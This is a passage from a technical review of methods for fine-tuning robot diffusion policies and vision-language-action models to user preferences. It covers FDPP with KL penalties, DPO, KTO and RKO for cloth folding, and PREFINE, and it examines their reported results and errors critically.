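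The check adds little work for someone who has already evaluated the original policy. The main difficulty is that a good policy produces few failures to score. A block-pushing policy with a 98% success rate would fail only about ten times in 512 attempts, and perhaps never by leaving the robot's hand on the far side of the table. A person could deliberately steer the robot through that failure and score the recording. A high score would show that the reward favours the behaviour, but not how likely training is to produce it.

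## Reinforcement learning with a penalty for leaving the original policy

The block-pusher learned to avoid the corner through FDPP, which rewards only the preference and relies on a KL penalty to preserve the robot's ability to do the task. Chen and colleagues developed FDPP at the University of California, Berkeley and Mitsubishi Electric Research Laboratories (MERL).

### From labelled pairs to a new policy

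FDPP has five steps:

1. Run the original policy and record the states it passes through.
2. Draw 1,024 random pairs of states and have a person mark which state in each pair is better, or that they are equally good.
3. Train a reward model on these answers with the Bradley–Terry loss.
4. Run the policy again and score each sequence of actions by adding up the rewards of the states it leads to.
5. Update the policy with reinforcement learning, subtracting a KL penalty, and repeat from step 4.

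In Push-T, a block-pushing task, the person compares positions of the hand. In the block-stacking task, the person compares how far apart the centres of the two blocks are, or how far one block is turned relative to the other.

The loss in step 3 skips pairs that the person marked as equal, so nothing in the training keeps the scores of two equally good hand positions the same. This may be one reason the Push-T reward model penalised the forbidden corner but also encouraged the hand to move to the other side of the table, which the user had not asked for. Counting a tie as half a vote for each state would discourage this, because the loss for a tied pair would be lowest when the two scores are equal.

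### Denoising as a series of decisions

Reinforcement learning adjusts the network's weights to make well-rewarded actions more probable. This requires knowing how an action's probability depends on the weights. A diffusion policy has no usable formula for this, because many denoising paths lead from random noise to the same final sequence of actions, and the probability of that sequence is a sum over all those paths.

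The probability of a single denoising step has an exact formula, because the network's prediction gives a mean and the sampler adds Gaussian noise of known size. FDPP therefore treats each step as a decision. The inputs are the robot's recent observations, the current noisy sequence and the number of steps left, and the decision is the next, slightly cleaner sequence. Only the finished sequence receives a reward. If the reward is high, training makes every step that led to it more likely. Chen and colleagues use 50 denoising steps and keep the sampler fully random, since a deterministic one would leave no probabilities to adjust.

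Under this objective, a sequence earns reward only for the states it passes through. If it keeps the hand out of the corner but pushes the block somewhere awkward, its reward does not fall. That is adequate for a preference that a person can judge moment by moment, but earlier sequences would get no credit for success at the end of an attempt. *REFINE-DP* (2026) fine-tunes a humanoid robot's diffusion policy for task success with a method called DPPO, which places a full denoising process inside every time step of the task. Later rewards then count towards earlier actions.

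FDPP updates the policy with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which takes several gradient steps on each batch of roll-outs. PPO's objective gives no extra reward for changing a decision's probability by more than a set fraction in one update, but changes can accumulate over many updates. With a limit of 20%, a decision could become about six times as likely after ten updates (1.2¹⁰ ≈ 6.2). FDPP uses the KL penalty to limit the total change.

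### A penalty that a computer can calculate

Ideally, the penalty would be the KL divergence between the final action sequences of the two policies. But since those sequences have no usable probability formula, neither does the divergence. Chen and colleagues replace it with a larger quantity that they can calculate, using a result that Fan, Watkins and colleagues (2023) proved in *DPOK* for image generators:

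KL between final sequences ≤ sum over denoising steps of the average KL at that step

The proof uses the data-processing inequality: discarding information never increases a KL divergence. The divergence between final sequences is therefore at most the divergence between whole denoising paths. The probability of a path is the product of the probabilities of its steps, so its logarithm is a sum, and the divergence between paths splits into one term per step. The starting noise adds nothing because both policies draw it from the same distribution.

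Both policies also add the same amount of noise at each step, with standard deviation σ, so each term reduces to:

KL at one step = ‖μ_new − μ_original‖² / (2σ²)

Here μ_new and μ_original are the means that the two policies give for the same noisy sequence. To calculate them, the computer keeps a frozen copy of the original network and runs both networks at every step.

If the sum of the divergences at each denoising step is small, the true divergence between the final action distributions must be small too. But the sum can be large even when the robot's actions have hardly changed. Suppose an action is a single number that starts as noise with variance 1, and each of two denoising steps adds noise with variance 1. If the fine-tuned policy shifts the mean up by 1 in both steps, the sum is 1 and the true divergence is 0.67. If it shifts the mean up by 1 and then down by 1, the sum is still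 1, but the true divergence is 0 because the final actions have the same distribution as before.

The sum also depends on the number of denoising steps and the noise at each step. A penalty weight that works with 50 steps may be wrong with 10, so a published weight is only a starting point for tuning.

### The objective and its sign

With the penalty subtracted, training maximises the average of:

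r(S, A) − α × [sum over denoising steps of the KL at that step]

S stands for the robot's recent observations, A for the sequence of actions and α for the weight of the penalty. Chen and colleagues print a plus sign before α here and in the gradient, and it remains in the version published at the ICRA robotics conference in May 2025. Taken literally, the plus sign would reward the policy for moving away from the original, and a larger α would change its behaviour more. In their experiments a larger α changes the behaviour less, so the code presumably subtracts the penalty. The plus sign may come from Fan and colleagues, who use it correctly because they minimise the penalty minus the reward. *Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models via Intermediate Distribution Shaping* (2025) maximises its objective, as Chen and colleagues do, but puts a minus sign before the penalty.

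The gradient also omits how changing an early denoising step affects the divergence at later steps by altering the noisy sequences they receive. Fan and colleagues ignore this effect to save computation and report that training still works well. FDPP uses the same gradient.

The penalty is also limited to situations the robot meets while practising. On the detour round the corner, the penalty pulls the robot towards what the original policy would do, even if that policy had never taken the detour and would act poorly there.

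### Results of the three tests

All three tests were in simulation. Push-T counts as a success if the block covers 90% of the target.

| Preference | Success | Average attempt length | Preference measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T: avoid a region | 98% → 90% | 58.2 → 120.2 steps | Attempts that avoid the region: 0% → 100% |
| Stacking: centre the blocks | 88% → 92% | 121.8 → 131.3 steps | Final offset: 3.91 → 0.94 cm |
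| Stacking: align the blocks | 88% → 96% | 121.8 → 118.2 steps | Final misalignment: 32.97° → 21.20° |

The first entry in the last column reverses Chen and colleagues' description of 0% and 100% as the share of attempts that enter the forbidden region. Their description would mean that fine-tuning made the robot enter it every time, but they conclude that the policy learned the preference, so the figures are almost certainly the share that stay out. They also write that fine-tuning shortened attempts for both stacking preferences, but their table shows that attempts became about nine steps longer when the preference was to centre the blocks.

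On the corrected reading, every Push-T attempt after fine-tuning met the preference, including the 10% that failed the task, so reporting only preference satisfaction would have hidden those failures.

The stacking preferences were only partly met. The blocks were still 21 degrees out of line on average at the end, which an owner who asked for a neat stack would notice. Chen and colleagues don't state how many attempts they used to calculate the success rates. If there were 50 per policy, the gains in stacking would be as uncertain as the loss in Push-T.

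### Why success fell in one task and rose in the other

If the changes are real, the overlap between preference and task probably explains them. The robot has to carry the red block to the green one to bring their centres together, and that is most of the task. If it never picks up the red block, the offset stays large and it gets little reward. A well-centred block is also less likely to fall off. Aligning the blocks overlaps less with the task, since the robot could turn the red block on the table without stacking it, but it still has to handle the block.

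Push-T has no such overlap, and the detour takes longer. The original policy also entered the region in every recorded attempt, so training could not simply make an existing behavior more common.

Meeting a preference incurs a larger penalty if the original policy rarely meets it. Let p be the probability that the original policy meets the preference in an attempt. By the data-processing inequality, a policy that always meets it must have a KL divergence of at least ln(1/p) from the original over the whole attempt. This minimum is 0.69 if p is 1/2 and 3.9 if p is 1/50. Training for a preference the original policy rarely meets therefore requires a weak penalty, which also protects task competence less. For stacking, the final offset and angle presumably already varied between attempts, so training could improve them with smaller changes to the policy.

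### What happened when the weight changed

Chen and colleagues trained policies with the penalty weight α set to 0.5, 0.2, 0.1, 0.05, 0.02, 0.01 and 0. In Push-T, the largest weights left the robot's behaviour almost unchanged. Lower weights brought its behaviour closer to what the reward model favoured, but the robot's success rate dropped sharply when the weight was small.

The paper describes the effect of the penalty weight as "more complex" for the stacking preferences. This is unsurprising if the reward overlaps with the task, because moving away from the original policy can then either help or hurt the robot's performance on the task. The paper doesn't report which weight produced the results in the table.

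The Push-T sweep is good evidence that the penalty controls a trade-off, but weaker evidence that a penalty is the best way to protect a task, because no experiment compared it with a reward that also included task success.

### Penalties in other experiments

Fan and colleagues tested their penalty by training an image generator on the prompt "A green colored rabbit". Without the penalty, some pictures had over-saturated colours and unnatural shapes. With it, the generator achieved a high reward and a high score from a separate model that rates appearance. *MAGNIFIED* (2026) reports a similar benefit for a model that plans a car's path. Over eight seconds, the average distance between the planned path and the path a human drove was 9% larger without the penalty than with a penalty weight of 0.1. The paper also warns that too strong a penalty may limit performance.

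Poyarkov, Staroverov and Panov (2026) report the most detailed recent test on a VLA in *Leveraging Offline Supervision for Efficient and Generalizable Reinforcement Learning*. They trained OpenVLA with PPO, rewarding progress in simulated tasks and penalizing departures from a frozen reference policy trained on 2,000 demonstrations. In most runs, they held the penalty's weight constant for 100,000 steps, then reduced it to zero over the next 200,000. The table gives success rates after a million steps.

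| Starting weight of the penalty | Success in familiar scenes | Success in unfamiliar conditions |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 75% | 64% |
| 0.1, then reduced to zero | 68% | 52% |
| 0.3, then reduced to zero | 82% | 63% |
| 0.6, then reduced to zero | 93% | 77% |
| 0.6 throughout | 86% | 75% |

Poyarkov and colleagues conclude that stronger guidance works better. But the run with a penalty weight of 0.1 did worse than the run with no penalty, which is hard to explain except by chance. Each setting had only one or two training runs.

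The experiment also differs from personalisation because the policy started out weaker than the reference, so it learned skills from the penalty that it did not yet have. Runs that started from the reference policy itself and used no penalty succeeded 87% of the time in familiar scenes and 69% in unfamiliar conditions. No reported run both started from the reference and penalised leaving it, as FDPP does.

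Reducing the penalty to zero made sense because the reward covered the task and could maintain task competence by itself. If the reward covered only the preference, nothing would protect that competence for the rest of training once the penalty was gone.

They also measured the divergence in the opposite direction, as KL(original ‖ new). The direction matters when a user wants the robot to stop doing something. Suppose the original policy goes left half the time and the user wants it to go left always. For a policy that goes left 99% of the time, KL(new ‖ original) is 0.64 and KL(original ‖ new) is 1.61. As the remaining 1% shrinks to zero, KL(new ‖ original), which FDPP uses, rises only to 0.69, while KL(original ‖ new) grows without limit. FDPP's direction is therefore better suited to forbidding a region.

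Another option is to set a fixed budget for the divergence. *Q-Learning with Scalar Adjoint Matching* (2026) varied such a budget in ten domains. In most, performance stayed flat or fell steadily as the budget grew, so the paper recommends a small budget as the default. The exception was a puzzle domain, where performance was better with a larger budget.

Researchers who reward true task success often drop the penalty. In *JKO-GRPO*, Kwon, Bai and colleagues (2026) set its weight to zero when training flow-based VLAs, which produce actions similarly to diffusion policies. They did, however, add a term that discourages moving actions too far in a single update. *Learning from Hindsight for VLA Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes a penalty alongside a success reward. *Trust Your Instincts* (2026), which trains VLAs on substitute rewards, uses one with an initial weight of 0.02. A penalty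 is easier to justify with substitute rewards, because the policy could learn to exploit their errors.

### Choosing the weight

Since a suitable weight depends on the reward's scale, the denoising process and the preference, it has to come from a sweep:

1. Decide how far the success rate may fall below the original policy's.
2. Train a policy at each of several weights, always starting from the original. The seven values used for FDPP are a reasonable pattern, because each is about half the previous one and they end at zero. If even the largest weight changes the behaviour noticeably, add larger ones.
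3. Run every policy from the same starting positions and plot success against satisfaction, with one point per weight. Measure satisfaction directly, for example from the hand's position, and not with the reward model used in training.
4. Discard any policy that another one beats on both measures. From the rest, choose the one with the highest satisfaction among those above the minimum success rate.
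5. Test the chosen policy on new starting positions, and report that result.

The last step corrects for luck, because even if all seven had a true success rate of 90%, the highest score from 50 attempts each would average about 95%.

Policies saved at different stages of training can go on the same plot. Stopping early also limits how far a policy moves from the original, so an early policy trained with a small penalty weight may do as well as a final policy trained with a larger one.

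A policy trained with zero penalty weight is worth including even though nobody expects to use it. If its success rate is acceptable, the preference and the task are compatible enough that the penalty may be unnecessary. If its success rate is too low but a middle weight gives acceptable results on both task success and preference, the penalty is preserving task competence as intended. If the success rate is below the minimum at every weight that produces the preferred behaviour, trying more weights is unlikely to help.

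### When to add a task reward

A task reward is a better choice than the penalty when no penalty weight gives acceptable results, or when the original policy almost never meets the preference and a penalty strong enough to protect task competence would prevent the robot from learning it. But a task reward requires a reliable way to detect success.

Deng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Prism-GRPO*, provide a simple form for the combined reward:

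reward = success + λ × quality

Success is 0 or 1, quality is a score from 0 to 1, and λ is between 0 and 1, so every successful attempt scores higher than every failed one. They used λ = 0.2 and measured quality mainly by how gently the robot touched objects other than its target. A preference score could replace the quality score. *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly adds a weighted reward learned from human feedback to the environment's reward.

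The average success rate can fall even if the reward ranks every success above every failure. In Push-T, the original policy succeeds 98% of the time and never satisfies the preference, so its average reward would be 0.98. The fine-tuned policy's average reward would be 0.90 + λ. With λ = 0.2, this is 1.10, so training would still favour the fine-tuned policy despite the eight-point drop in success rate. With λ = 0.05, it is 0.95, so training would favour the original policy over the fine-tuned one and would have to find a policy better than both.

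λ is therefore the largest loss of success that training should accept in exchange for the preference. If the new policy's average reward is at least as high as the original's, its success rate cannot be more than λ lower, because the preference term can add at most λ. An owner who will tolerate a five-point loss can set λ to 0.05. The weight of a KL penalty has no such direct meaning. The guarantee covers only the scenes in which the robot practises, and it assumes that the success signal is correct and that training does not lower the combined reward.

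The training algorithm's reward scaling can undo this. Deng and colleagues use a variant of group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which runs several attempts from the same scene and compares each with the others. If a policy succeeds 98% of the time, about 85% of groups of eight contain only successes, so a success reward alone gives the policy nothing to learn from in those groups. The quality term still distinguishes between the attempts, but standard GRPO divides the differences in reward by their standard deviation, so the quality term has the same effect in these groups whether λ is 0.2 or 0.02. Deng and colleagues leave that division out.

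In four simulated two-armed tasks, with five training runs per setting, a reward combining success and quality reached target success rates with up to 56% fewer attempts than a success reward alone, and also improved quality. The paper proves that a small update in the combined direction improves both success and quality if their gradients do not oppose each other. It assumes this condition and uses measures of quality, such as gentle contact and smooth motion, that tend to help the task. The results are therefore more relevant to preferences like centred stacking than to avoiding a forbidden corner, where the two gradients may well conflict.

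The KL penalty can remain at a low weight alongside a task reward. The penalty is most useful when a learned classifier detects success, because a policy that stays close to the original has fewer opportunities to exploit the classifier's mistakes.

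## Training directly on comparisons between behaviours

FDPP trains a reward model on a user's comparisons, then uses reinforcement learning to raise the reward. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced DPO, which combines these steps for language models. DPO trains the policy directly on the comparisons, with no reward model and no new roll-outs.

### The DPO loss

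With a KL penalty, the best policy multiplies each behaviour's original probability by exp(reward/β) and divides by Z. Rafailov and colleagues turn this formula round:

reward = β × ln(new probability / original probability) + β ln Z

Every policy therefore implies a reward, which is high for behaviours it chooses more often than the original policy did. The Bradley–Terry formula needs only the difference between two rewards. Z is the same for two behaviours in the same situation, so it cancels. If the user prefers behaviour A to behaviour B, the loss is:

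loss = −ln σ(m), where m = β × [ln(new A / original A) − ln(new B / original B)]

The function σ(m) = 1/(1 + e^−m) gives the probability of the user's answer under the implied reward.

Training starts from the original policy, and a frozen copy of it supplies the original probabilities throughout. The constant β determines how far the new policy must move. For example, m must reach 2 to predict the user's answer with 88% confidence. This requires the odds of A over B to increase by a factor of 7.4 (e²) when β = 1, and by a factor of 55 (e⁴) when β = 0.5.

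This constrains the policy less than the KL penalty in reinforcement learning does. The loss keeps falling as m grows, so if the user's answers are consistent, the policy keeps moving until training ends. The loss also includes the original policy's probabilities only for the behaviours the user compared. Lee, Jeong and colleagues (2024) found in *BAPO* that this kind of anchor did not prevent forgetting when they personalised language models.

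### One update, worked through

Suppose the block-pusher chooses between three behaviours. It makes a detour round the corner in 60% of attempts, pushes the block straight through the corner in 30%, and parks its hand on the far side of the table in 10%. Only the first two complete the task. The user compares a detour with a push through the corner and prefers the detour.

Suppose also that training can change only one weight, which multiplies the hand's distance from the corner. In units of 5 cm, the distance is 1 for the detour, 0 for the corner and 6 for the parked hand. Before the update, m is 0 and the loss is ln 2, or 0.693. With β = 1, the slope of the loss is −0.5, so a learning rate of 0.4 raises the weight by 0.2. This multiplies the three probabilities by e^0.2, 1 and e^1.2, and rescaling then makes them add up to 100%.

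The last column of the table shows the same update for a policy with a separate weight for each behaviour.

| | Original policy | After update, one shared weight | After update, separate weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detour (preferred) | 60% | 53.7% | 68.0% |
| Through the corner (rejected) | 30% | 22.0% | 22.8% |
| Hand parked far away | 10% | 24.3% | 9.3% |
| Detours per push through the corner | 2.0 | 2.4 | 3.0 |
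| Loss | 0.693 | 0.598 | 0.513 |

With the shared weight, the loss falls and the detour becomes more likely relative to the corner route, as the user wanted. But the detour also becomes rarer overall, and the success rate drops from 90% to 76%. This is because the update favours distance from the corner, and the parked hand is farthest from it. This drop cannot happen with separate weights, but a neural network always shares weights between behaviours.

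### When the preferred behaviour becomes rarer

Razin, Malladi and colleagues call this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024). When they used DPO on a single question to train OLMo-1B to prefer the answer "No" over "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 on average, and much of it went to "Yes". In a more realistic test, they trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to prefer refusals over harmful answers, and its refusal rate on unsafe requests dropped from 74.4% to 33.4%.

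Displacement was worse when the model represented the two answers similarly. This is a concern for robots because comparisons about style deliberately pair similar behaviours, such as two ways of picking up a mug. Razin and colleagues reduced the problem by removing the pairs whose answers were most similar, which worked better than adding a supervised term to the loss. But when the preference is about style, this could remove most of what the user wanted to teach.

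The lost probability does little harm if it goes to equally good behaviours. But according to *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026), earlier work found that DPO tends to reduce performance on mathematics and reasoning, where only a few answers are correct. Precise grasping is probably similar, since most small changes to a good grasp make it worse.

Diffusion policies need a different form of the loss because the probability of a finished action sequence has no usable formula. The usual solution replaces each log-probability with the network's error in predicting the added noise. Relative to the original policy, training then lowers this error on preferred sequences and raises it on rejected ones. Displacement can still occur because, as *Diffusion-SDPO* (2025) points out, the gap between the two errors can widen even while the error on the preferred sample rises.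 Its method adjusts each update so that, to first order, the error on that sample does not rise. In a toy problem in *Geometry-Aware Preference Optimization for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026), DPO moved generated points away from the curve that contained all the training data, which for a robot would be equivalent to producing movements that no demonstrator made.

The loss alone doesn't show any of this. Someone training a robot with DPO can also track the probability the policy assigns to the preferred behaviours and to some of the original demonstrations. For a diffusion policy, they can track the noise-prediction error on both instead.

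### Why robots rarely produce matched pairs

A language model can answer the same question twice, but a robot that has folded a shirt cannot fold it again until someone spreads it out, and the shirt will not lie exactly as before. Recorded data doesn't solve this either, because two recordings hardly ever contain exactly the same camera image. When the two behaviours being compared come from different situations, their values of Z differ and no longer cancel.

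One option is to compare whole attempts from the same starting state, which is easy in a simulator. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) did this with OpenVLA in *GRAPE*. They ranked attempts by a weighted sum of three scores: task success, the probability the policy gave the attempt, and a cost function that a language model wrote for an objective such as avoiding collisions. They paired the best attempts with the worst and trained on these pairs with the DPO loss. For a whole attempt, the logarithm in that loss becomes a sum over the attempt's steps. The original policy served as the reference, and LoRA limited which weights could change.

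In simulation, training for safety reduced the collision rate from 66.5% to 46%, while the success rate rose from 27.5% to 37%. A version trained for task completion reached 42.5% success, so emphasizing safety gave up 5.5 points. Leaving task success out of the ranking lowered average success from 43.1% to 34.4%. The tests covered the tasks the policy had trained on and variations of them, so they don't show whether OpenVLA lost other skills.

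### Learning from good and bad labels

Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO) needs no pairs. Someone labels each behaviour good or bad, and training maximises a value for each one:

value of a good behaviour = σ(r − z)

value of a bad behaviour = σ(z − r)

Here r = ln(new probability / original probability), and z is the KL divergence between the new and original policies. A good behaviour scores well if r exceeds z, meaning its probability has grown by more than the policy's average drift. Good and bad behaviours can be weighted differently. The method is named after two psychologists who studied how people value gains and losses relative to a reference point.

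KTO makes it easy to include unpaired failures, such as an attempt in which the hand never moved, but it does not prevent displacement by itself. In the block-pusher example, labelling the detour good and the corner bad, with both labels weighted equally, moves the shared weight in the same direction as DPO does.

*Robotic Policy Learning via Human-assisted Action Preference Optimization* (Xia, Yang and colleagues, 2025) adapts KTO for VLAs. A person watches the robot and takes over when it is about to fail. The ten actions before the takeover count as bad, and the person's corrections count as good. The method, usually called Action Preference Optimization, therefore trains the robot to complete the task rather than to suit anyone's personal preferences. It gives more weight to good actions that the policy predicts poorly and to bad actions that the policy still comes close to choosing.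 The comparison with the original policy and the term z discourage the policy from drifting.

They also tested the old tasks, which few studies of this kind do. After adapting OpenVLA to three changed scenes, such as one with a new background, they tested it in the original scenes. They trained every method on 20 new attempts and 20 original demonstrations per task.

| Method | Success in the original scenes |
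|---|---|
| Before adaptation | 39.3% |
| Action Preference Optimization | 45.3% |
| KTO | 39.3% |
| DPO on whole attempts, as in GRAPE | 35.3% |
| DPO on single actions | 33.3% |
| Imitation of old and new data (DAgger) | 30.7% |

The figures are consistent with 50 attempts on each of three tasks, so a difference between two rows is uncertain by about 11 points. Action Preference Optimization beats imitation by more than that, but its gain over the original policy is within that margin. DPO on single actions was also at a disadvantage because Xia and colleagues made its bad actions by adding random noise to the policy's own actions, and these noisy actions may not resemble real mistakes. The mixed-in demonstrations helped every method, so the results do not show how well any of these losses would preserve the old skill without those demonstrations.

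### Folding clothes the way a user likes

The most direct test of these methods on personal preferences is *Preference Aligned Visuomotor Diffusion Policies for Deformable Object Manipulation*, published in February 2026 by Moletta, Welle and Kragic at KTH in Sweden. They used two real robot arms and three folding tasks, which they call trousers, sleeves and T-shirt. Each task had three folding styles, making nine preferences.

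For each preference, one style was the goal, another was to be avoided, and the third was what the original policy already did. The original policy learned from 100 demonstrations. The preference data had 60 winning demonstrations of the desired style and 60 losing ones of the style to avoid. A person recorded 20 of the 60 by taking over from a partly trained policy, which gave examples of how to recover from its mistakes. Demonstrations averaged between 24 and 29 seconds, so a user would need to record nearly half an hour of folding.

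Moletta and colleagues compared five ways to train a diffusion policy:

- DPO contrasts each winning demonstration with one losing demonstration.
- Relative preference optimisation (RPO) contrasts each winner with every loser in the training batch and gives more weight to losers whose camera images look similar. At the setting they used, a loser with an image similarity of 0.9 counts 7.4 times as much as one with 0.6.
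- KTO labels each demonstration as winning or losing.
- RKO, their own method, is KTO with weights based on RPO's similarity measure. It concentrates on winners and losers that are hard to tell apart.
- Ordinary diffusion training imitates only the winning demonstrations.

The recordings in each DPO pair showed the garment in different positions, so they did not share a situation and Z did not strictly cancel. The printed equations for KTO and RKO have the wrong sign and, taken literally, would train the robot to predict the winning demonstrations worse. The robots did learn the preferred styles, so the code presumably uses the usual sign, as in the DPO loss in *ColorFLUX* (2026), a paper on colouring old photographs.

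The robots attempted each preference ten times per method. They earned partial credit for each correct pick and place, and scored 1 for a complete fold in the preferred style. The table shows the published scores averaged over the three styles for each job.

| Method | Trousers | Sleeves | T-shirt | All nine | Preferences on which it beat ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.56 | – |
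| DPO | 0.68 | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.55 | 5 of 9 |
| RPO | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.51 | 0.61 | 7 of 9 |
| KTO | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.66 | 8 of 9 |
| RKO | 0.76 | 0.70 | 0.61 | 0.69 | 9 of 9 |

Only RKO beat ordinary training on every preference, and DPO was no better than ordinary training on average, although Moletta and colleagues write that the preference methods consistently beat it. RKO's overall lead over ordinary training is 0.13, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.03 to 0.22, estimated from the spread of the scores. Its 0.03 lead over KTO could easily be chance.

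They also varied the number of winning demonstrations from 20 to 95 for one trouser style and one sleeve style. RKO usually did better than ordinary training, but it was the worst method with only 20 trouser demonstrations. Counting a score of at least 0.75 as a success, they estimated an 87% probability that RKO was better on trousers and 70% on sleeves. Removing RKO's similarity weights makes its loss almost the same as KTO's, and RKO did worse without them. But KTO beat the full version of RKO on sleeves at 35 and 65 demonstrations, so some of these differences are probably noise.

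The comparison with ordinary training also mixes several effects. The preference methods had the losing demonstrations and started from a policy that could already fold the same garment. Ordinary training didn't have those demonstrations and started from a policy for a separate folding task. Moletta and colleagues report that this pretraining made no significant difference, but they did not fine-tune the original policy by imitation on the 60 winning demonstrations. Without that baseline, which most people would try first, the study doesn't show that a contrastive loss is worth the extra recordings.

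They also didn't test the original folding style afterwards. They base their claim that the methods retain knowledge from the original policy on how well the robots learned the new style. The score doesn't separate core task competence from style either, because a neat fold in the wrong style would lose points. A second score for whether each fine-tuned policy left the garment folded, in any style, would have helped to distinguish them.

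### Keeping reward while reducing violations

*PREFINE* adds to DPO a term meant to protect the original skill. Verma, Kulur and colleagues (2026) presented it at the AAMAS conference as a way to make a trained policy safer without losing reward. The user supplies 100 safe attempts that also earned high reward, and 20 unsafe ones.

To get pairs from the same situation, PREFINE takes a recorded state and asks the current policy for another action. If the recording is safe, its action counts as preferred and the policy's as rejected. If the recording is unsafe, the labels are the other way round. The loss is:

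loss = average over safe data of [DPO loss − λ ln(new probability of the safe action)] + average over unsafe data of [DPO loss]

The λ term is ordinary imitation learning on the safe attempts. It raises the absolute probability of good actions, which DPO alone does not guarantee. The same combination for language models is called Regularized Preference Optimization. It is also abbreviated RPO, but it is unrelated to the cloth study's method.

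The pairs are noisy because the policy's own action may be safer than the recorded one. Verma and colleagues report that about 70% of comparisons for a simulated running cheetah had contradictory safety labels early in training, and 62% still did later. They rely partly on the imitation term to keep this noise from ruining the policy.

PREFINE was tested on 12 simulated tasks, none of which involves manipulation. In some, simulated animals and other walkers run under a speed limit. In the others, cars, balls, drones and a point-shaped robot move along a course or to a goal. In the table, reward and cost are on the benchmark's normalised scales, and a cost below 1 counts as safe.

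| Task | Reward, before → after | Cost, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Ant, speed limit | 0.93 → 0.93 | 8.04 → 0.13 |
| Half-cheetah, speed limit | 0.99 → 0.86 | 8.01 → 0.15 |
| Hopper, speed limit | 0.93 → 0.66 | 8.24 → 0.33 |
| Swimmer, speed limit | 0.94 → 0.62 | 6.34 → 0.36 |
| Walker, speed limit | 0.93 → 0.75 | 9.81 → 0.03 |
| Car to goal | 0.44 → 0.38 | 3.69 → 0.30 |
| Point to goal | 0.64 → 0.40 | 2.82 → 0.24 |
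| Ball, circle | 0.89 → 0.71 | 3.73 → 0.35 |
| Ball, run | 0.95 → 0.41 | 3.88 → 0.41 |
| Car, run | 0.99 → 0.93 | 1.89 → 0.38 |
| Car, circle | 0.97 → 0.54 | 4.58 → 1.23 |
| Drone, run | 0.84 → 0.57 | 6.77 → 0.42 |

Safety improved greatly, and 11 of the 12 policies ended below the limit. The evidence that PREFINE keeps the original reward is much weaker, since average reward fell from 0.87 to 0.65 and only the ant and the running car kept more than 90% of theirs.

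Some of that loss is unavoidable, because a runner that earns reward for speed must earn less under a speed limit. But at least part of it was avoidable on the car's circular course, where a slower method called SafeDICE reached a reward of 0.62 with a cost of 0.91, better than PREFINE on both. Plain imitation of the safe attempts did about as well as PREFINE on the ball's circular course and the drone task, but stayed far above the safety limit on all five speed-limit tasks.

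When Verma and colleagues removed the imitation term, the policy became even safer, but its reward collapsed within the first 10,000 training steps. A language-model study with a similar loss, *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026), suggests how the term helps. In that study, the implied reward of rejected answers fell to −14.2, while the implied reward of preferred answers stayed within 0.08 of zero, so the probability of preferred answers barely changed.

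How large λ has to be depends on the policy. In the block-pusher example, the preference part of the loss pushes the shared weight up with a force of 0.5, and imitation of the detour pushes it down with a force of 0.2λ. The first update therefore still makes the detour rarer if λ is below 2.5. If λ is above 2.5, the update makes both the detour and the path through the corner more common, because a single weight cannot favour the detour over both alternatives. A real network has many more weights, but it can learn to separate the detour from the parked hand only if doing so lowers the loss on the training data.

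## Forgetting in large pretrained robot models, and mixing old data with new

PREFINE uses an imitation term, and Xia and colleagues mixed in the original demonstrations. Both methods protect the old skill by keeping examples of it in the training data. A VLA may need such examples for many tasks, not only the one the preference concerns.

### Preferences after ordinary tasks, or together with them

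Li and colleagues provide the most direct evidence. They fine-tuned π0.5 with LoRA in three ways, always from the same base model:

- Preference-only training used just the demonstrations of single preferences from LIBERO-PeRM.
- Sequential training used the ordinary LIBERO tasks first and the preference demonstrations afterwards.
- Mixed training used both sets of data together.

The first row of the table gives the success rate when the prompt includes no preference. The other rows give preference satisfaction, which counts failed attempts as zero.

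| Test | Preference-only | Sequential | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No preference stated (success) | not reported | 52.3% | 91.0% |
| Motion preferences | 85.4% | 67.4% | 66.1% |
| Skill preferences | 76.7% | 72.1% | 89.3% |
| User profiles | 85.2% | 81.0% | 91.3% |
| All preferences | 82.5% | 74.7% | 84.5% |
| Preferences only implied by the prompt | 42.6% | 68.3% | 70.1% |

As described earlier, the order of training caused most of the 39-point gap in the first row. Sequential training also did worse than preference-only training on all three kinds of preference, although its second stage used the same preference data. Learning the ordinary tasks first therefore did not visibly help the robot learn the preferences.

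The main drawback of mixing is that success on motion preferences fell from 90.0% with preference-only training to 66.9%. Dividing satisfaction by success gives 95% for the preference-only policy and 99% for the mixed one, so the mixed policy finished fewer tasks, but when it did finish, it almost always moved as the user had asked. The ordinary demonstrations, which show the robot moving at its usual speed, therefore don't seem to have taught it to ignore requests such as "slow down". Li and colleagues don't explain why success fell on motion preferences, and mixing raised success on skill preferences from 78.9% to 89.3%.

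The paper's standard deviations are small (0.4 points for the 52.3%, for example), but they come from ten tests of one fixed policy, so they don't measure variation between training runs. A 39-point gap is unlikely to result from that variation, but the eight-point gap between sequential and preference-only training could.

The missing entry in the table matters more. Preference-only training is what someone personalising a robot would probably try first, and Li and colleagues don't report how well that policy still did ordinary tasks. Suppose it kept only 52.3%, like the sequential policy. A user who asks for a motion preference in a share q of attempts would then be better off with preference-only training if:

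85.4q + 52.3(1 − q) > 66.1q + 91.0(1 − q)

This holds when q is above about two thirds. If preference-only training preserved more of the ordinary skill, the threshold would be lower.

In the last row, both policies that had trained on LIBERO's ordinary tasks scored far above the one that had not. This suggests another benefit of ordinary data, which seems to depend on including the data and very little on the order of training.

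Li and colleagues did not test a fourth option, training on ordinary tasks first and then on preferences with some ordinary data mixed in. This matches the situation of an owner whose robot already works.

### Which demonstrations to record

A preference learned in one layout may not carry over to another. When Li and colleagues tested the preference-only policy on the same tasks and preferences in new layouts, its success rate fell from 85.0% to 37.5%, and satisfaction fell from 82.5% to 28.4%.

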